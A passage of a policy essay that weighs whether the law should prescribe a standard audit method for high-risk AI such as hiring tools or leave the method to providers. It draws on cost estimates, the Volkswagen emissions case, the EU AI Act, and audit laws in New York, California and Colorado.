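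NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, summarises comments on both sides. The company Protofect wrote that firms have few incentives to commission outside audits unless the law or their customers demand them, and the trade union federation AFL-CIO called voluntary evaluations insufficient. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before release. Figures on how many providers of high-risk systems voluntarily pay for audits would be much better evidence than these opinions from interested parties.

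The premise is easier to defend for a common procedure than for audits in general. A provider that adopts a strict test alone may look worse than a competitor that reports pooled ratios, so each has a reason to wait for the other. A large enough customer could solve this problem. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the most advanced AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. A public health service could do the same for hiring tools, but this requirement would not apply to providers that sell only to private employers.

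A legal mandate might not be enough either. New York has one for hiring tools, and few employers have published an audit.

### Premise 5: does the gain exceed the cost?

The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre told NTIA that an audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Another group replied that this was modest compared with the cost of developing a system. For the most advanced AI developers, Brundage and colleagues guess, "with very high uncertainty", that the lightest audits would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the most thorough ones several million dollars a year.

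Suppose an audit of a hiring tool costs $300,000. A provider that scores a million applicants a year would pay 30 cents per applicant, while one that scores 10,000 would pay $30. If a wrongful rejection costs an applicant $3,000 on average, the audit must prevent 100 of them to justify its cost. That is possible only if the large provider wrongly rejects at least one applicant in 10,000, or the small one at least one in 100. This calculation overstates the audit's benefit, because someone else usually gets the job, so society loses less than the rejected applicant does.

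A large fixed cost is therefore a strong reason to exempt small providers or give them a simpler audit. NTIA also lists ways to reduce the cost. A standards board could save everyone from developing their own standards, and governments or trade associations could help with compliance.

These figures cover the cost of having any audit. A standard audit should be compared with an audit whose method the provider chooses. A common procedure could be cheaper because auditors would not have to design their tests from scratch each time, but somebody would have to pay to write and revise it. The net benefit would be the value of comparable results to buyers, regulators and applicants, minus the harm from faults that the standard test misses.

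Nobody appears to have measured that gain for AI. The nearest evidence is the Gujarat experiment, where the estimated benefit was several times the cost. But the plants under the old rules also had a standard audit, so the benefit came from making auditors honest, not from standardising their work. The fifth premise is plausible for tools that score very large numbers of people, but it is a guess for other tools.

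### What the advocates would fix

Farley and Lansang make the most direct case for a mandate. They would require outside auditors to audit at least some AI systems under established standards, and an oversight body to certify and inspect those auditors. An audit would cover the data, the model and the way the organisation uses it. They don't want an identical test for every system, since a test that works in one field may not be enough in another.

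Farley and Lansang also think the oversight body should be able to demand methods that auditors find difficult. They cite *Nuvio v. FCC*, in which an American court upheld an order giving internet telephone companies 120 days to connect emergency calls to local services, despite one company's objection that this wasn't feasible. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court has since stopped deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers, so Congress would have to grant this power explicitly.

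Manheim and colleagues agree that AI needs independent audits and common standards, but they oppose a fixed standard audit. They call the current production of standards "actively harmful" because the standards are inconsistent and soon out of date. They argue that a standard written for ChatGPT at its release would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023, when the product had a new underlying model and could handle images.

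One proposal is a standing board that would keep revising audit methods, with working groups for particular uses. It would rely mainly on principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and add some minimum rules. The proposal is based on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting standards and issues guidance when new questions arise. The board would answer the objection that a uniform test may stay wrong for years, as long as the board acted quickly and the industry didn't capture it. But the proposal may be hard to get through a legislature. California's lawmakers removed a standard-setting commission from SB 813 before passing the bill.

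Brundage and colleagues, who write only about the most advanced AI, would standardise the steps of an audit, the structure of the report and what counts as sufficient evidence, but let auditors choose their methods within that framework. They also want a body like the PCAOB, with government-approved standards, to supervise auditors. Some of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably benefit from compulsory audits.

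| What the law can fix | Farley and Lansang | Manheim and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an audit happens | Compulsory for at least some systems | Left to lawmakers | Compulsory for some government purchases; a wider mandate left open |
| Who carries it out | Certified outside auditors | Independent outside auditors, ideally alongside internal ones | Accredited outside auditors |
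| The procedure | Official standards for data, model and use | Principles and minimum rules that a board keeps revising | Common steps and criteria, with pre-registration where possible |
| The metric | Varies with the use | Varies with the use | The auditor chooses |
| The pass mark | No number, but systems must respect existing legal rights | Mostly left to regulators, though the board could define tests that models must pass | The auditor sets it within the common criteria |

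They propose standardising parts of the procedure and supervising the people who follow it. None of them proposes that the law set a single metric and pass mark for all high-risk AI, so their proposals are more modest than the five premises might suggest.

Proposals differ on what should happen after a system fails an audit. Farley and Lansang suggest suspending the provider's legal liability while it repairs the system, so that companies have less reason to hide faults from auditors. Manheim and colleagues fear that companies will use audits to find and fix faults without the public ever hearing about them. They want auditors to report such failures even if the company fixes them before release. A law could do both, but providers would still have some reason to hide faults, because their customers would read the auditors' reports.

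## The argument for leaving the method to providers

An opponent of a standard audit can accept that hiring tools need testing. On this view, the law should state what a system must achieve and let each provider decide how to show that its system achieves it, much as the AI Act does now. The argument rests on five claims:

1. High-risk systems and their uses differ too much for one procedure.
2. The science of measuring AI systems is too immature to write into law.
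3. Providers will work towards a fixed test, which will soon be out of date anyway.
4. There are too few competent auditors, and small firms can't afford them.
5. Duties on outcomes, liability and inspection after release can protect people instead.

Diversity, immature science and gaming are reasons not to fix a method in law, but they don't justify letting the provider choose it. An independent auditor could choose instead, as auditors in Illinois will. The case for letting the provider choose depends on whether outside auditors are too scarce or too expensive, and on whether anyone would catch a provider that chose badly.

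### Do the systems differ too much?

Suppose a face recognition program wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a thousand. If an office uses it to check each visitor against the one employee he claims to be, an impostor has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting in. If the police use it to compare a suspect's photograph with 100,000 faces, it will produce about 100 false matches. The software and the metric are the same, but the police need a much stricter pass mark than the office does.

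The available evidence also differs between systems. Someone testing face recognition knows whether two photographs show the same person. A lender learns who repays, but only among the people who got a loan. For the hiring tool, there may be no right answer beyond the opinions of recruiters. In opposing SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that established standards organisations need thousands of experts, working in specialised committees over many years, to write standards for such different fields. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the Chamber's comments.

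This is a good argument against a single audit for all high-risk AI, which hardly anyone proposes. It is much weaker against a separate standard audit for each use. In hiring, for example, an audit can measure the selection rates of any tool that selects applicants, whether it reads CVs or analyses recorded interviews.

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission considered separate laws for different uses of AI, and gave New York City's proposal on hiring tools as an example. It found that separate laws could take account of each use's context, but might contradict each other when several applied to the same system, and could take a very long time to pass. It preferred a single law with common requirements. These objections concern separate laws, and a single law could still set different tests for hiring and credit.

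### Is the science too immature?

NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) reports that people who sent comments to the agency disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria, and about whether audits should be compulsory. Among the opponents NTIA cites, the HR Policy Association, which represents large employers, wanted no compulsory outside audits in employment because there were no mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of health insurers, called third-party audits "immature as a mechanism to detect or mitigate adverse bias". The Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, wanted industry to assess itself.

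On the other side, the research group GovAI recommended requiring outside audits of the most general models before and after release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that voluntary measures would not overcome companies' commercial incentives. NTIA recommended that regulators require audits of designated high-risk systems where they have the authority to do so, but thought the scope of these audits should depend partly on how mature audit methods are.

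The opponents were right that some measurements are immature. In one study of fairness audits, changing only the random seed altered more than half of the recommendations. But other measurements need no new science, such as counting how many men and women a supermarket interviews or sampling 59 training batches. NTIA sets a similarly modest minimum for audits, which should be able to check the claims a company makes about its system's performance and limits, and about its internal controls.

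Immature science is also a problem for the provider. If nobody knows how to measure whether the hiring tool is fair, the provider's choice of method deserves no more trust than a legislature's.

Defenders of leaving the method to providers can reply that people in a young field learn by trying different methods, which is true if they can compare the results. Under the AI Act, however, each provider keeps its test reports in a file that customers have no right to see. Providers could therefore try many methods without anyone learning which ones work.

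Waiting for better science won't settle every dispute. Chouldechova's proof that equal error rates and equal predictive value can conflict holds even with perfect data, so a legislature that puts off choosing between them will face the same choice in ten years.

### Volkswagen and the fixed test

Cars provide the best-documented case of companies designing products to pass a compulsory test. From 1990, the EU measured the exhaust emissions of new models in a laboratory, where each car followed a fixed 20-minute driving cycle. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that recognised the laboratory test, switched on the emissions controls needed to pass, and switched them off on the road.

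Other manufacturers' cars also did better in the laboratory than outside it. Some manufacturers adjusted the brakes for the test or took advantage of loose rules on tyres. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) gives estimates of the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, in grams per kilometre:

| | 2001 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 170 | 118 |
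| On the road | 182 | 165 |
| Gap | 12 | 47 |

The official figure fell by 52 grams, but the road figure fell by only 17. This is strong evidence that a fixed test loses value as companies learn it.

The test was also slow to change. Work on a new laboratory test began in 2007. In 2011 the Commission's scientists reported that cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory, but the EU didn't adopt the new test until 2017. A hiring tool's provider could replace the underlying language model many times in ten years.

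After the scandal, the EU prescribed better tests rather than letting manufacturers choose their own. New models must now also pass a test in real traffic, with measuring equipment attached to the car. Manufacturers must declare any program that alters the emissions controls, national authorities must check cars already in use, and independent groups may run tests of their own.

Diesel cars approved under the previous standard emitted about 450 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on average. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car available in Germany had passed the road test, which had a limit of 168 milligrams per kilometre. But the road test doesn't cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7°C, and the European Court of Auditors warns that manufacturers may design cars to do well only under the conditions it covers.

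Companies can also exploit a test by doing badly on it. The EU planned to set later carbon dioxide targets as percentage cuts from 2021 levels, which gave manufacturers a reason to make those levels high. The Commission looked at 114 vehicles approved under the new laboratory test and found that manufacturers had declared emissions that were on average 4.5 per cent higher than the measured ones.

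The Volkswagen case shows the risk of relying on one predictable test, but it does little to support letting providers choose their own. Volkswagen needed illegal software to pass the official emissions test. If it had been free to design the test, it could have picked a gentle driving route without breaking the law.

For the hiring tool, the closest equivalent to a road test is the impact ratio at each employer, calculated at the cut-off the employer actually uses. A law could also prescribe how auditors write test CVs, but not the CVs themselves, so that each audit used new ones. This would make it harder for providers to train the tool on the test CVs in advance.

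### Are there enough auditors, and who can afford them?

In their letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business associations called the existing supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent". Europe has a shortage too. The European Commission cited delays in designating the bodies that carry out conformity assessments among its reasons for proposing to amend the AI Act in 2025.

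In their letter, the business groups objected that there was not yet a profession of certified auditors who were "standards-based and standards-bound". They wanted such a profession, along with clear standards by which the public and the courts could judge an auditor's report. This is close to what advocates of a standard audit want, so the letter isn't really an argument for leaving the method to providers.

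Yet TechNet and the California Chamber both objected to SB 813, which would have created a body to write such standards. They had other reasons too, but legislators may have to wait a long time to require audits if they need standards first and can't set up a body to write them.

Advocates reply that demand for audits will lead more people to become auditors. New York's experience partly supports them, since researchers found 116 published audits within about 16 months of the start of enforcement, although the quality was uneven. California has started with a register of auditors, which makes it easier to find them and to exclude bad ones, but firms have little reason to train staff for audits that nobody is required to buy.

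The number of auditors needed also depends on what the law covers. Suppose an audit of a hiring tool takes 30 working days and an auditor works 200 days a year. Auditing 1,000 tools a year would then take 150 auditors, which seems achievable within a few years. Finding enough auditors to cover every high-risk use at once would be much harder.

The main official estimates of cost come from Europe and date from the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act:

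| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Meeting the Act's requirements, per system | €6,000–7,000 |
| A notified body's review of the documents, per system | €3,000–7,500 |
| A notified body's audit of the quality management system | €1,000–2,000 a day |
| A new quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,400 a year |

The first three figures are from the European Commission, which assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. The last is from CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study. CEPS published the figure to correct a claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, and stressed that only a company with no quality management system would pay the full cost.

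The quality management system, which is not an audit, is by far the largest cost in the table. Article 17 requires it even when the provider assesses itself, so letting the provider choose the method doesn't save that money.

The document review, on the other hand, looks too cheap. The Commission expected it to take one to two and a half days, which is enough time to read a test report but not to test a hiring tool. For comparison, the Commission estimated that the conformity assessment of a laptop costs about €25,000. The US Chamber of Commerce's estimate of hundreds of thousands of dollars is probably for a far more thorough audit.

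Even the cheap review would burden very small firms. Its €7,500 cost is about 4 per cent of the €174,000 in value that an average small or medium-sized firm adds each year. The share is 11 per cent for a firm with fewer than ten employees and about 0.01 per cent for an average large company. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) nevertheless rejects exempting small firms from the Act, because a small software company can affect millions of people. It would be better to base the depth of an audit on the number of applicants scored.

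Choosing their own method also costs providers money, as the EU found when its standards were late. A large company can pay lawyers and statisticians to design and defend a method, but a company with twelve engineers may prefer to follow instructions. Cost is therefore a reason to keep a standard audit cheap for small firms, but not a clear reason to do without one.

### Can liability and later inspection do the job?

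How providers test their systems may not matter if the law forbids discriminatory results, lets victims sue and has inspectors examine suspicious systems. Colorado came close to trying this with its 2024 law, the first broad state law on high-risk AI. The law required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to manage risks and write impact assessments, but it set no metric or pass mark.

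The law never took effect. Legislators tried and failed to amend it in 2025. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued, arguing that parts of the law violated the US Constitution's guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. In May the legislature replaced the law, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The replacement dropped the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a US privacy group.

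The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 and gives people rights after a decision goes against them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises these rights. Suppose the supermarket chain rejects a woman in Denver because the tool gave her a score of 58. The chain must already have told applicants that it uses such a tool, and it must explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. She can ask it to correct false information about her and have a person reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible.

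These rights could help an applicant whose CV the tool misread. But she wouldn't learn from them that women score four points lower on average, because an explanation of her own result contains no information about other applicants. She could still sue under older discrimination laws, but her lawyer would need records of many applicants and an expert to choose the data, the metric and the significance test. A duty on outcomes therefore still requires a method, which the parties to a lawsuit have to choose after the harm has happened.

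Colorado abandoned its main duty on outcomes before it applied, so it offers no evidence on whether such duties work. Its experience does show that leaving the method open is not enough to make a law acceptable to business. Crenshaw (2026) criticizes even the narrower replacement in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce. He asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, and complains that Colorado published no estimate of the costs.

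California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day and include a duty on outcomes as a condition of an exception. Companies must normally let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a human. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an exception for a tool that an employer uses solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided that the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on the exception should have evidence of both.

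Large penalties don't guarantee good behaviour either. The risk of them didn't deter Volkswagen, which had to set aside more than $9.7 billion for settlements in the United States and pay a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. By February 2019, no EU member state had punished a manufacturer for breaking the rules on approving cars, although some had imposed fines under other laws. Volkswagen's case doesn't show how many other companies the threat of penalties deterred, but a company that expects to escape detection has little reason to fear even a large fine.

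Regulators need staff to detect violations. The European Commission estimated that each member state might need between 1 and 25 full-time employees to supervise the AI Act. If each inspection took one person 20 days of a 220-day working year, a country could carry out between 11 and 275 inspections a year across hiring, credit, education and every other high-risk use. Suppose a provider saves €50,000 by skipping its bias tests and would pay €1 million if caught. Skipping them makes financial sense if the chance of being caught is below 5 per cent.

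Unlike a standard audit, liability and inspection cover harms nobody predicted. A court could act on the penalty for career breaks even if the official test looked only at names. Liability and inspection are therefore a valuable addition to an audit, but there is little evidence that they can replace one.

### Positions since the NTIA comments

Some large AI developers have moved towards supporting mandates. OpenAI defended voluntary commitments in its comments to NTIA but supported both Californian audit laws in September 2026. The company also urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Anthropic made a similar shift between 2024 and 2026. Both companies were mainly concerned with the most capable models, so their shift offers little support for compulsory audits of hiring tools.

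Trade associations have changed their positions less. The software industry's BSA had told NTIA that it favoured compulsory impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. It opposed the Californian laws because national and international standards were still developing. TechNet had called compulsory outside audits premature, and by 2026 it was also warning of a patchwork of state rules. Both associations have members who would have to pay for the audits, but a developer facing three incompatible state procedures would have a fair complaint. That complaint is at least as good an argument for a national standard as for no standard.

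### Designs between the two positions

A law can prescribe the procedure and let the provider choose the metric. It might require the hiring tool's provider to use each employer's own applicants, draw samples at random, report every test it ran and show the margin of error. The provider could then no longer rely on the pooled ratio of 0.87. But it could still advertise 81 per cent agreement with recruiters, although the tool finds only half of the suitable candidates. The hospital might also be unable to compare two tools whose providers had chosen different metrics. This design suits uses where people agree on what counts as good evidence but not on what fairness requires.

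If each sector had its own test, audits could again be compared within a sector. Two hiring tools would face the same test, while exam-marking software would face another. But this approach would require more committees, leave gaps for uses that no committee has reached, and duplicate work for a provider whose software scores both job applicants and borrowers. If legislators took this route, hiring would be a sensible place to start, because many of the mistakes are already known from New York.

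Alternatively, a regulator could publish a default method and require any provider that departs from it to give reasons. Suppose the default is to calculate an impact ratio for each employer. A provider whose customers each have 40 applicants a year can't calculate a reliable ratio, so it might run paired applications through the system instead and explain why. Small firms would get ready-made instructions, and a provider with a better method wouldn't have to wait ten years for a new standard. The AI Act's rules on common specifications are a strict version of this design.

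A default makes audits somewhat less comparable than a fixed test would, and it needs a regulator with enough staff to read providers' reasons for departing from it and reject bad ones. Otherwise, providers would soon learn which excuses work. If the regulator can do this, a default meets the objections about diversity and ageing better than a fixed test does.

The lightest requirement would let providers choose any method but make them publish it, including the tests they discarded. Disclosure is a small burden, and it would let researchers learn from the variety that defenders of open methods value. But readers would have to judge the audits themselves. The hospital's purchasing manager may know how to interpret a sample of 200 applicants, but a rejected applicant probably won't, and can't choose a different tool anyway. Providers would also ask to redact trade secrets, as Illinois allows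 developers to do.

Legislators could also delay a mandate until pilots have tested the method. Anthropic argued in 2024 that the way to find suitable standards was to build a prototype of the testing regime and gather evidence about it. The July 2026 version of SB 813 would have allowed voluntary pilots for the same purpose. In a useful pilot, two auditors would independently apply the draft method to the same 20 hiring tools. If they disagreed on eight verdicts, the method would not be ready.

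The providers that volunteer for a pilot are likely to be those with the least to hide, so the pilot may make the method look easier to apply than it is. Applicants also go without protection in the meantime, and opponents gain time to repeal the mandate, as Colorado's legislators did with a law before it took effect. A start date in the statute reduces that risk because legislators would have to vote to change it, but Colorado's law had a start date and was still repealed.
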